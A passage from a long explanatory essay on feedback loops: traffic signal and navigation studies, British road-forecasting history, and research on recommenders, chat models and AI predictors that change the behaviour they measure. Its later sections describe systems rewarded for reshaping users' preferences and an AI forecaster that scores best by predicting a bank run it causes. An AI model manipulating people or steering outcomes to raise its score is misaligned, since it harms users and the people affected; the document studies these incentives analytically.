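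Liu's point doesn't depend on what drivers do next. When a city replaces timings based on old traffic counts, some of the improvement might have come from any competent retiming. Champaign had the opposite problem because its adaptive system was compared with a well-tuned plan. We therefore can't rank the systems by comparing percentages from different cities, even if drivers respond the same way everywhere. By July 2026 about 20 cities were taking part in Green Light, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026), so better evaluations could soon be done in many more places.

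### More cars and higher speeds in Shanghai

Shanghai's traffic police use AI to manage signals at more than 1,200 junctions, according to Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026). Average speeds reportedly rose by 4.1 percent at these junctions, by 14.3 percent on 15 key road sections and by 12 percent in five central areas. The system can also propose changes to lanes, so better signal timing may not account for all of the improvement.

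Near Changhai Hospital, cars waiting to enter a full parking lot were blocking the road. Xinhua reports that after the police coordinated the signals at 20 surrounding junctions, traffic flow rose by 14.9 percent and average speed by 13.2 percent, according to data from navigation services. The report doesn't mention a control group or give the dates of the comparison.

A traffic count records how many cars get through, not how many drivers want to, so the extra 14.9 percent is not necessarily induced demand. Clearing a blocked junction raises the count even if nobody makes a new trip. Some of the extra cars may also have come from streets outside the area, and others may reflect ordinary traffic growth.

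If trips within the area covered the same distance as before, each driver spent about 12 percent less time there, but there were 14.9 percent more drivers, so the total time cars spent in the area rose by about 1.5 percent. Residents therefore had slightly more traffic around them at any given moment. Whether the city as a whole saved time depends on where the additional cars came from, as it did in Cottbus.

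Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed, about 21 percent at 13 junctions, and a fall of about 19 percent in a congestion index. It gives no traffic volumes, so the same calculation isn't possible for Beijing.

### How the record compares with road building

| Place | Comparison | Traffic volume |
|---|---|---|
| Champaign | 2013 with 2015, then off and on in early 2017 | Mostly unchanged or lower in the 2017 test |
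| Pittsburgh | March with June 2012 | About 5% higher |
| Boston | Dates not given | Not given |
| Shanghai (hospital area) | Dates not given | 14.9% higher |
| Beijing | Dates not given | Not given |

None of these evaluations reports results from similar streets that kept their old signals, and none tracks drivers who move to parallel streets. The longest covers a few years on one corridor. By contrast, Duranton and Turner studied road building in 228 metropolitan areas over two decades, and Amedi linked new roads to the odometer readings of cars in 2,568 neighborhoods.

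Official research on signals has also focused on early effects. Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 20 years of American government work on adaptive signals in *Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report*. The traffic effects it covers are short-term ones, such as reduced congestion and delay. If drivers take a year to change their routes, or several years to buy a car or move, a short-term study will overstate the lasting benefit.

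The elasticities from road building cannot simply fill this gap, because they describe how total driving responds when the capacity of a whole metropolitan area grows, and retiming nine junctions hardly changes that capacity. Most of the response to a project of that size will probably come from drivers who switch streets. A program on the scale of Shanghai's might change total driving measurably, but speeds at the treated junctions are not enough to show whether it did.

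### Forecasts that hold after drivers react

Unlike an adaptive signal, which can give a street more green time, a navigation app can only change what drivers know, and they are free to ignore its advice. Jon Bottom studied how to forecast traffic under these conditions before smartphones existed, when drivers usually got advice from radio, roadside signs and special receivers in cars. In his doctoral thesis, *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance* (2000), he calls route guidance consistent if the forecast behind it still holds after drivers react to it.

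Bottom divides this process into three steps. A guidance map, G, turns forecast traffic conditions, C, into messages. A routing map, D, turns the messages into drivers' route choices, and a loading map, S, turns those choices into traffic conditions. Guidance is consistent if

C = S(D(G(C))).

This is the fixed point that Grunberg and Modigliani described for public forecasts, with people's reaction split into separate steps. Separating the steps is useful because real guidance omits much of what the forecaster knows and may reach only some drivers.

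Bottom illustrates this with an example in which 100 drivers set out in each period and have three routes. They first choose between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2, with a message sign at the split. An accident then cuts the capacity of route 1 to 10 cars per period.

| Cars per period | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a normal day | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Forecast if everyone knew about the accident | 10 | 30 | 60 |
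| Result of guidance based on that forecast | 13 | 37 | 50 |
| Result of consistent guidance | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The forecast in the second row implies that 40 drivers will reach the sign, so the traffic center directs three quarters of them to route 2. But drivers learn about the accident only at the sign, so the usual 50 arrive. The quarter who continue on route 1 are too many for it, and the queue grows until it blocks the split and closes route 2 as well. If the center had accounted for drivers not knowing about the accident beforehand, it would have directed 80 percent of them to route 2, and both routes could have carried their traffic indefinitely.

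Consistency corresponds roughly to performative stability. It makes the forecast correct, but it doesn't minimize travel time, and several consistent forecasts may exist. It also depends on the model of drivers' behavior, so if the center in this example overestimates how many people obey the sign, its guidance will be wrong on the road even though it is consistent in the model.

When an app publishes yesterday's travel time as today's forecast, the forecasts can swing back and forth forever instead of settling on a consistent value, as happened for the short route in the earlier example. Bottom tested the method of successive averages, which moves the forecast toward each new outcome in ever smaller steps. If the steps in that example are half of the gap between forecast and outcome, then a third, then a quarter, a first forecast of 20 minutes becomes 23.2, then 21.5, then 21.6, which is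 very close to the correct 21.64.

In Bottom's simulations with moderate random variation, this method found consistent guidance in every case, and a related averaging method was often two to four times as fast. With more random variation in route choices and traffic, the forecasts varied too much to be a reliable basis for advice.

Forecasting isn't always necessary for route guidance. Bottom describes simulations by Pavlis and Papageorgiou (1999) of dense road networks where drivers had many chances to change route. Guidance based on current travel times led to almost the same traffic as guidance based on the times drivers went on to experience. Frequent updates can largely replace a forecast when drivers can still change route. They are much less useful on a long highway with few exits, where a driver may learn about a queue only after passing the last exit before it.

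### How many drivers follow the same advice

Bottom notes that an app's effect on traffic can be ignored when very few people use it. Its advice may help those users but won't noticeably change conditions for anyone else. The effect grows as more drivers follow the same advice, and it can make traffic better or worse.

The two-route example from the beginning shows how this can happen. At first 2,000 drivers take the short route and 5,000 take the long one. Suppose an app recommends the short route to some of those 5,000, everyone who gets the recommendation follows it, and the app doesn't update until they have finished their trips. The standard delay formula gives these travel times in minutes.

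| Share of long-route drivers who switch | Short route | Long route | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 23.3 | 19.4 |
| 20% | 15.2 | 22.0 | 19.1 |
| 32.5% | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 60% | 50.0 | 20.1 | 41.5 |

When 10 percent switch, they halve their travel time and ease traffic on the long route for those who stay. Only the 2,000 drivers already on the short route have longer trips, by a minute and a half. When 60 percent switch, the drivers who follow the advice take twice as long as before.

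An app that updated continuously would avoid the last row, because it would stop recommending the short route once both routes took the same time. But that happens at 32.5 percent, the user equilibrium, where the average trip takes as long as it did before anyone had the app. To reach the lower average of 19.1 minutes, the app would have to leave 4,000 drivers on a route that takes almost seven minutes longer than the other. Users who wanted the fastest route would have good reason to switch apps.

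These averages also leave out everyone who isn't driving. If the short route runs through a residential neighborhood, drivers save time but residents get more traffic. In the Cottbus simulation, the bypasses similarly became quieter and the center noisier. The simulated commuters found the routes through the center by trial and error over hundreds of rounds. An app could show those routes to a driver new to the city on the first trip, so the same diversion might happen much sooner.

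Bottom's simulations and the Cottbus model cannot replace field measurements of how much traffic apps divert onto local streets. Traffic counts can show that a residential street became busier after an app spread, but road works or congestion on the main road could also have caused the increase. Attributing it to the app also requires knowing which drivers were following the app's advice, and usually only the company that runs the app has those records.

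### When bad advice reduces later compliance

How many drivers follow route advice can depend on how good past advice was. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026) modeled this response in an evacuation in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*. In each period, a planner recommends routes to groups of travelers, who either follow the recommendation or take a familiar route. Their probability of following it depends on the difference in travel time, on familiarity and on how well earlier recommendations worked. If a diversion proves slower than the usual route, later travelers are therefore less likely to follow recommendations.

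The planner has to estimate the strength of these effects from the routes people take. Guo and colleagues compared it with planners that minimized only the current period's cost, using simulated travelers and data from the eastern Massachusetts highway network. The farsighted planner had lower costs both on average and in the worst cases, even when the shortsighted planners were given exact information about how travelers would respond and it was not.

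In this simulation, knowing how people respond helped less than planning for the consequences of their response. A shortsighted planner can correctly predict how many travelers will accept its next recommendation and still leave many of them on the road when time runs out. The objective penalizes this heavily, as it should in an evacuation, so planning ahead might help less in an app that guides commuters. Commuters also make the same trip every day, so they have more chances to learn whether the advice is good.

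The planner can learn about compliance only when it recommends something other than the familiar route. When it recommends the familiar route, the data look the same whether a traveler who takes it is following the advice or ignoring it. A navigation app that mostly confirms drivers' habits could therefore record excellent compliance, but its data would not show how many drivers would follow it onto another road.

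## How an objective drifts from its purpose when people respond

When a city times its traffic signals to minimize delay per car, its purpose is usually to help people get around easily. If the new timings attract more cars past homes and schools, delay per car can keep falling while the streets become noisier and harder to cross. Objective drift is this growing gap between what a stated objective rewards and what people adopted it to achieve, caused by people responding to the optimization.

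Results can also get worse while the goal stays valid, because the best setting has changed. In Smith's two-road example, the engineer and the drivers both wanted shorter trips, but the engineer calculated each reset for traffic that the reset then changed. A bank that refits its default model to last year's borrowers has the same problem, even if it only wants accurate predictions. Both the engineer and the bank can keep their objectives and do better by anticipating how people will respond.

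Goodhart's law covers cases where a proxy loses its link to the goal because people aim at the proxy. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. A family that learns this can buy more books, and the number then reflects knowledge of the model instead of an interest in reading. Similarly, suppose a highway agency judges itself by the average speed on its main route and holds cars back at the entrance ramps to raise it. Some drivers cut through nearby streets to avoid the wait. Speed on the main route rises, but it no longer shows how quickly people get home.

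In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas described a different problem, now known as the Lucas critique. A statistical relation that held under one policy may fail under another, because people's decisions produced the relation and those decisions depend on the policy. A forecast can therefore be wrong even when the forecaster measures exactly what they care about. A planner makes this mistake by counting trips on a congested road and assuming the number will stay the same after the road is widened. A hospital makes it by expecting the old relation between patients' profiles and readmission to hold after it introduces a new program of extra care.

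Finally, people's preferences may change, and the standard of success may change with them. A family that moves to a suburb beside a new highway may come to see driving everywhere as normal and want more highways. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The fan will probably rate the recommendations highly, even though the same person might not have wanted them as a casual listener.

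### Planning British roads from traffic forecasts

For decades, British governments forecast traffic growth, calculated how much road space it would need and tried to build that much. Critics called this "predict and provide." In *Revising the history of 'Predict and Provide'*, Goodwin (2019) dates the approach from 1958 to 1994. It started with a 1958 paper by Glanville and Smeed, which began a long research program at the government's Road Research Laboratory.

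In a 1968 manual, the Ministry of Transport forecast that traffic on rural roads would grow by 83 percent between 1960 and 1970 and by 265 percent by 2000, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament. At that time the ministry still allowed for the extra traffic that large road schemes attracted. In the late 1970s it stopped doing so, except in special cases such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for the decision. He mentions two suggested motives, simplifying the modeling and strengthening the case for roads the ministry considered essential.

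At the time, standard appraisals assumed that traffic would be the same with or without a new road. Goodwin explains that objectors could not challenge traffic forecasts at road inquiries because the forecasts were, in effect, policy. Two objectors brought a legal challenge, but the government took the case to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and won in *Bushell v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1980). According to Hansard (1980), the government's view was that an inquiry could discuss how officials applied national assumptions to a scheme, but not the assumptions themselves.

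Traffic then grew faster than the government's high forecast in four of the five years from 1984 to 1988. Over the whole period it rose by about 27 percent, compared with 16 percent in the high forecast (Hansard, 1989). The government responded with new forecasts of 83 to 142 percent more traffic by 2025. In May 1989 the transport secretary told Parliament that, in light of these forecasts, the road program would more than double, from over £5 billion to over £12 billion (Hansard, 1989).

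In June 1989 a minister confirmed in Hansard that the stated purpose was still to relieve congestion. But the forecast now determined how much road to build, and the appraisal counted the time that the forecast traffic would save. A scheme could therefore pass the official tests by carrying the expected traffic, whether or not drivers spent less time in queues. In 1991 Goodwin and others pointed out in *Transport, the New Realism* that even the doubled program could never keep pace with the forecast growth. On the government's own figures, the objective had changed from relieving congestion to carrying as much of the forecast traffic as possible, and no minister had needed to announce the change.

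Higher traffic forecasts also made each scheme look more valuable. Suppose the 20-minute road from the earlier example is at capacity today and the government plans to widen it by 10 percent. With today's traffic, the standard delay formula predicts a saving of 57 seconds a trip. If traffic first grows by 83 percent, the predicted saving is 10.7 minutes, and if it grows by 142 percent, it is 32.6 minutes. But with 142 percent growth, the formula also predicts that the trip would take over two hours without the widening. Most drivers would change their route or destination, or stay at home, long before delays reached that level. Goodwin observes that ignoring such responses makes the future look too bad without the new road and too good with it, and both errors exaggerate the benefit.

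### Did the new roads produce the growth?

In March 1990, a minister was asked how the road program would affect traffic. He replied that the new figures were "demand forecasts, not targets", attributed traffic growth mainly to the economy, and said that better roads would not measurably affect the overall level of demand (Hansard, 1990).

He was probably right about the main cause. Even in the American cities where traffic rose in proportion to highway capacity, most of the growth over two decades had other causes. But his claim that roads had no measurable effect was hard to reconcile with London's orbital motorway, the M25. It filled with traffic from its first day, according to TransportXtra's *1989 not a bad year to launch a transport magazine*, and less than three years later the government planned to widen it. The Victoria Transport Policy Institute cites a 2021 study by Metz, which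 found that an M25 expansion was followed by up to 23 percent more traffic after two to three years and no increase in speed. Some of that traffic may have come from other roads.

Later traffic figures can't show how strong the loop was. Goodwin reports that official forecasts made from 1989 onward consistently overestimated national traffic growth, and TransportXtra notes that the government built hardly any of the 1989 program. Fewer roads may have led to less traffic, but the forecasts may also have been too high for other reasons.

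The government eventually asked its Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA), of which Goodwin was a member, whether better roads bring traffic that would not otherwise exist. SACTRA concluded in 1994 that they can, and recommended that appraisals allow for it. The transport secretary published the report that December and accepted that traffic might sometimes rise by more than the usual methods allowed for. He promised to check all national schemes still in planning. But he also maintained that new roads did not generate many entirely new trips, and said the evidence was too weak for any simple rule about how people use the time they save (Hansard, 1994).

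The report strengthened the case against predict and provide, but it did not end the road program by itself. The government had already cut the program in its November budget, a month before the report was published. For *Why Did UK Governments Cut Road Building in the 1990s*, Melia interviewed 32 people, including six former ministers. He attributes the cuts partly to a rational response to changing transport conditions and partly to public opinion, which a mass protest movement had influenced.

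### Less delay per car, more delay in total

Even if a city correctly forecasts how people will respond, it still has to decide which result it wants. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour use a residential street and each loses 60 seconds at the lights. The city retimes the signals, 300 more cars an hour start using the street, and each car now loses 50 seconds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per hour | 1,000 | 1,300 |
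| Delay per car | 60 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Total delay in each hour | 16.7 vehicle-hours | 18.1 vehicle-hours |
| Traffic noise | – | About 1 decibel louder |
| Average wait to cross on foot | 44 seconds | 90 seconds |

The noise figure assumes that cars drive at the same speed as before. The last row is for a slow walker who crosses away from the lights and needs a gap of 10 seconds between cars. If cars pass at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of τ seconds is

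(e^(qτ) − 1 − qτ)/q.

The exponential term makes the wait grow much faster than the traffic, so 30 percent more cars double it.

A signal engineer would defend the goal of reducing delay per car, which fell by a sixth. Residents would want a quiet street that is easy to cross. They might not notice one more decibel, but an elderly person would certainly notice waiting a minute and a half to cross. The city's traffic manager would ask where the 300 extra cars came from. If they came from a bypass where each lost 90 seconds, the total delay for all 1,300 drivers fell from 24.2 to 18.1 vehicle-hours, and the manager could call the project a success.

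If the 300 cars are making new trips, total delay rose, but an economist could still defend the new timings. The original drivers save 2.8 hours between them, and by the rule of a half the newcomers gain another 0.4 from trips they now find worth making, so drivers as a group are better off. Whether the objective has drifted therefore depends on why the city adopted it. Reducing delay per car still serves the city's purpose if that was only to help drivers, but the objective has drifted if the city also wanted the street to work for residents.

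People can also make choices that benefit themselves but slow everyone else. *Beyond 'Predict and Provide'* gives an example from Goodwin in which 5 percent of travelers switch from the bus to a car. They each gain 3.7 minutes, but the average traveler loses 4.8. A survey of only the new drivers would show an improvement.

### From roads to recommenders and chat models

The road record might seem to show what will happen when recommenders and chat models optimize for human behavior. That argument needs five premises:

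1. The operator chooses its actions using a measure of people's behavior.
2. Those actions change the behavior.
3. The changed behavior affects the operator's later choices.
4. The measure becomes a worse guide to what people wanted.
5. What people wanted stays the same, so there is a fixed standard for judging the measure.

Operators of all these systems rely on measures of behavior. Cities count cars and delays, and video platforms count clicks. Developers train chat models partly on people's comparisons of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

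There is also good evidence that each kind of system changes behavior, but the size of the response on roads is not a guide to its size in other systems. Every extra driver makes a road slower and so less attractive, which limits the response, whereas an extra viewer doesn't make a video worse and may even attract more viewers. Evidence about chat models has to come from studies of chat models, such as the experiments that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites on how conversations with AI change people's beliefs.

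Feedback reaches the operator at different speeds. An adaptive signal detects extra cars within minutes, while a new highway may affect the next national forecast years later. A recommender can learn from clicks within a day. Feedback reaches a chat model only if the developer uses later conversations or ratings to update it, or if it keeps a memory of its user. The people who rate answers for training may also be paid workers whose views differ from those of the model's users.

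Evidence of a feedback loop doesn't by itself show that an objective has drifted, because the measure may not become a worse guide when people respond. In the Cottbus simulation, the time saved across the whole network grew after drivers changed their routes. But in British road planning, officials calculated time savings for a fixed amount of traffic, and those figures became misleading once drivers responded.

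The comparison is weakest on whether people's wants stay the same. Drivers' wish to arrive sooner is fairly fixed. A driver who takes a shortcut and gets stuck still wanted a quick trip, and timing the trip can show that the advice failed. Over decades even this standard becomes less reliable, because people arrange their lives around roads. Goodwin describes cities where it becomes impossible to live without a car. Residents may then want wider roads because earlier planning left them no other way to travel, even if their underlying tastes haven't changed.

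A recommender or chat model can influence wants more directly. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Such preferences are much more typical of someone deciding what to watch than of someone trying to get to work. They also distinguish short-term wants from goals, identities and values, which can conflict. A person may want another video now and also want to be someone who reads in the evening. Clicks measure only the first want, but months of recommendations may change both.

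### Whose preferences count?

If a system can change what people want, somebody has to decide which version of a person should judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard model of choices made in steps. In the ordinary model, an action a takes the world from state s to state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues let the reward also depend on the person's cognitive state c, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can change both s and c, so the total to maximize becomes

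the sum of R_c(s, a, s′) over all steps.

This formula is incomplete until someone specifies which c to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives over time, it favors exposing him. The total reaches +100 after three exposures and keeps rising, even though Bob's original self would object to every one.

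Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts as a skeptic. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep exposing him, and will try to win him back if he later changes his mind. Using initial preferences can even lead a system to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

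Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can favor changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old wishes, or cause misery in pursuing them |
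| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that path, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden | Often allows little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The current person, looking one step ahead | Can still favor clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
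| Privileged reward | One version of the person that someone has chosen as correct | Requires a contestable choice of version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which permits a plan only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. Among those plans, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This would allow influence that every version welcomes, such as a lesson that both the student and the later graduate value. In Bob's case it allows no influence, because the skeptic and the believer disagree.

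More information about Bob would not solve the problem, since Carroll and colleagues already assume full knowledge of his preferences and how they change. The same numbers could apply to someone who dislikes opera, sits through one performance and then loves it. Many people would welcome being led to opera but condemn leading someone to conspiracy theories, although the mathematics is identical. The cases differ in whether the change was legitimate, which the ratings don't measure. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences.

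Tomašev and colleagues summarize the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 proposal that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. Under this proposal Bob's earlier values count, but a system that can influence his future values can still gain by changing them, because those count too. Tomašev and colleagues also draw on L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences transform people in ways they cannot assess beforehand. An assistant that holds users to their current values might keep them from such experiences.

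### Assistants that hold people back

Tomašev and colleagues model this danger. V stands for a user's values, M for an assistant's record of those values, and E for the values that would best suit the user's circumstances. In the simplest version, these change over time according to

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

The assistant pulls the user toward its record with strength α, and the user learns from circumstances at rate w. The assistant updates its record at rate λ. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the user's values eventually trail behind E by

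v(α + λ)/(λw).

With the simulations' default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), users without an assistant trail by 0.04. An assistant with the default strength of α = 0.1 doubles this gap to 0.08, and one with α = 0.5 raises it to 0.24. The distance between the user and the assistant is v/λ, or 0.02, regardless of the assistant's strength. The stronger assistant therefore seems to match the user just as well, so the user has no reason to trust it less even though it holds them further back. Updating the record five times as fast reduces the gap of 0.24 to 0.08.

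These results depend on treating E as the right target. If E followed a passing fashion, the same assistant would be helping its users keep their principles. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making ethical prescriptions, but the model still needs a standard outside the user's own preferences, similar to the privileged reward in Carroll and colleagues' list.

Their assistant also doesn't try to maximize anything, so frequent updates can only help. But a system that maximizes its user's current approval can gain by changing what the user approves of. Constantly updating its record of the user's preferences can reward that influence. Keeping an old record risks locking in the old preferences. Carroll and colleagues add that periodic retraining may not undo lock-in, because Bob the believer would ask for more conspiracy theories.

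Kanwal and Tran propose judging how preferences develop instead of choosing one version of the person to satisfy. They want changes in values to be coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and they want people to keep their ability to act. These conditions can distinguish opera from conspiracy theories, which the ratings alone could not. But the developer still has to decide what counts as manipulation, and whether Bob's approval of his new beliefs comes from reflection or is another effect of the exposure.

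## When a predictor or chat model is rewarded for changing people

A recommender can change what people want even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Its developers can also train it in a way that raises its score when people change. A viewer might end up watching nothing but football in either case, but the difference matters once engineers improve the system. Better optimization finds more ways to raise the score, so influence that raises the score will tend to grow, while influence that doesn't affect the score may grow or shrink.

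### Side effects and incentives

In the earlier click example, the video platform influences visitors under both the stable model and the optimal one. Routine retraining takes the sports fans' higher click rate as given, so it doesn't reward a model for having raised that rate, and the influence is a side effect. If the platform instead picks the model with the lowest loss after visitors react, it rewards a model for making visitors easier to predict, and it promotes football more heavily as a result.

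The period over which a recommender is rewarded also matters. A myopic recommender picks whatever is most likely to get a click now. It may still change people a great deal, for example by showing them clickbait, but its training doesn't favor clickbait for its effect on next month's clicks. A recommender rewarded for clicks over a whole year can do well by giving up a few clicks today to build a taste that is easy to satisfy later. That taste need not make the viewer more predictable, since it might be easy to satisfy because the platform has plenty of videos that suit it.

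A learner may also fail to respond to an incentive that exists. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, say an incentive exists if a behavior would improve measured performance. They call the incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. They worried about hidden incentives because a seemingly harmless change to the training method might reveal them.

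### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's data that the system causes. They don't consider it bad in general. A working collision alarm, for example, prevents the crashes it predicts, as intended. But a news site meant to predict clicks can become more accurate by driving away the readers it predicts badly, which its designers probably didn't want.

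Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests for whether a learner exploits such shifts. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but reduces it by 1 at the next step if the other number has a variance of 1.

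The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. It gets these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes a full point off the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set the program to count only the current reward, so it should defect every time, and with ordinary training it did.

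They then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, which means using one learning process to improve another. It trains many learners side by side, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often cooperated. In the prediction test, they often made the deliberately bad guess.

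Part of the explanation is that selection is based on results over a longer period than each learner optimizes over. But learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, which left no time for a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is already receiving the better rewards when selection happens.

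The same correlation can mislead a learner even without selection. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In that experience, cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection. Q-learning therefore overestimated the value of cooperation, and in some runs the estimate stayed about equal to that for defection. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although Krueger and colleagues had set it to ignore the future completely.

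Training each model only on immediate clicks is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. If a company tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one people use most, it is also selecting on longer-term results, and could favor a version that happens to build habits.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a different learner benefits from any changes it made to the previous copy. In both simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

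The remedy did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news site. There the recommender predicts which kind of article a reader will click and puts it at the top of the page. Readers become more interested in the topic at the top, and those who find it uninteresting visit less often. The site can gain accuracy by changing its readers' interests or by changing who its readers are. (Fybish and Susnjak call a change in who appears in the data a sampling feedback loop.)

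Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers also changed faster. Typically only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, the method caused more change when accuracy was above about 60 percent and less when it was below.

The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that if news sites change people, the choice of training method can affect how much. It isn't evidence that news sites do change people, because the researchers wrote the readers' reactions into the simulation.

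### Why certainty earns a forecaster a better score

A pure predictor only makes forecasts, unlike a system that chooses videos or sets traffic lights. Some researchers have proposed building powerful AI this way for safety, as an "oracle" with no goals of its own. The natural way to reward it is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting the probabilities it believes. But that guarantee assumes the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption.

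One common choice is the quadratic rule. If the forecaster gives the outcome that occurs a probability of pᵢ, the score is

2pᵢ − (the sum of the squares of all the forecast probabilities).

Like the squared loss in the click example, this rule gives an honest forecaster a better expected score when the event is more certain. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, that score is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain event. Every strictly proper rule has a similar property, so a forecaster who can influence the event can gain by making it more certain.

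Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are therefore all correct once readers have reacted. Applying the quadratic rule to this formula gives the following scores.

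| Forecast of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The AI gets its highest score by forecasting a 100 percent chance of a run, which makes a run almost certain. That forecast is more than five percentage points too high, but the score gains more from the greater certainty than it loses from the error. The AI's best forecast that keeps the bank safe is 3 percent, which scores lower. The score does not depend on whether depositors lose their savings.

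Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case in which exactly one forecast is correct but a different one scores better. If the way people react varies smoothly and somewhat randomly from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a correct one, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

The size of the error depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event whose probability moves by α points for each point the forecast moves, the paper's bound for the quadratic rule works out to an error of at most α/2. If α is 0.2, the forecast can be off by at most ten percentage points. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10.

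For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, in a model that also allows for audits.

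Another option is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its effect on events. If the newspaper repeatedly retrains it, its forecasts will settle at a stable point, which here is always a correct forecast. The first forecast determines which stable point it reaches. Starting at 50 percent leads down to 10, and starting at 70 leads up to 90. The bank may still fail, but the AI isn't choosing between a safe bank and a failing one based on its own score.

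### Setting predictors against each other

Ordinary training on past records doesn't reward a forecaster for influencing events, because those events are over. Hudson (2025) suggests in *Joint Scoring Rules* several ways the problem could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Population-based training or competition between companies might select models whose forecasts happen to influence events favorably. A model trained on history might also keep pursuing accuracy in a setting where its forecasts affect events.

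Hudson's main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent risk without extra care and a 20 percent risk with it. With routine retraining, the forecast for these patients would swing back and forth across the threshold. A predictor that minimized its average squared error would forecast exactly 70 percent. The unit would then withhold the extra care, 90 percent of these patients would die, and the error would be 0.13. With any forecast above 70 percent, they would get the extra care and most would survive, but the error would be at least 0.41.

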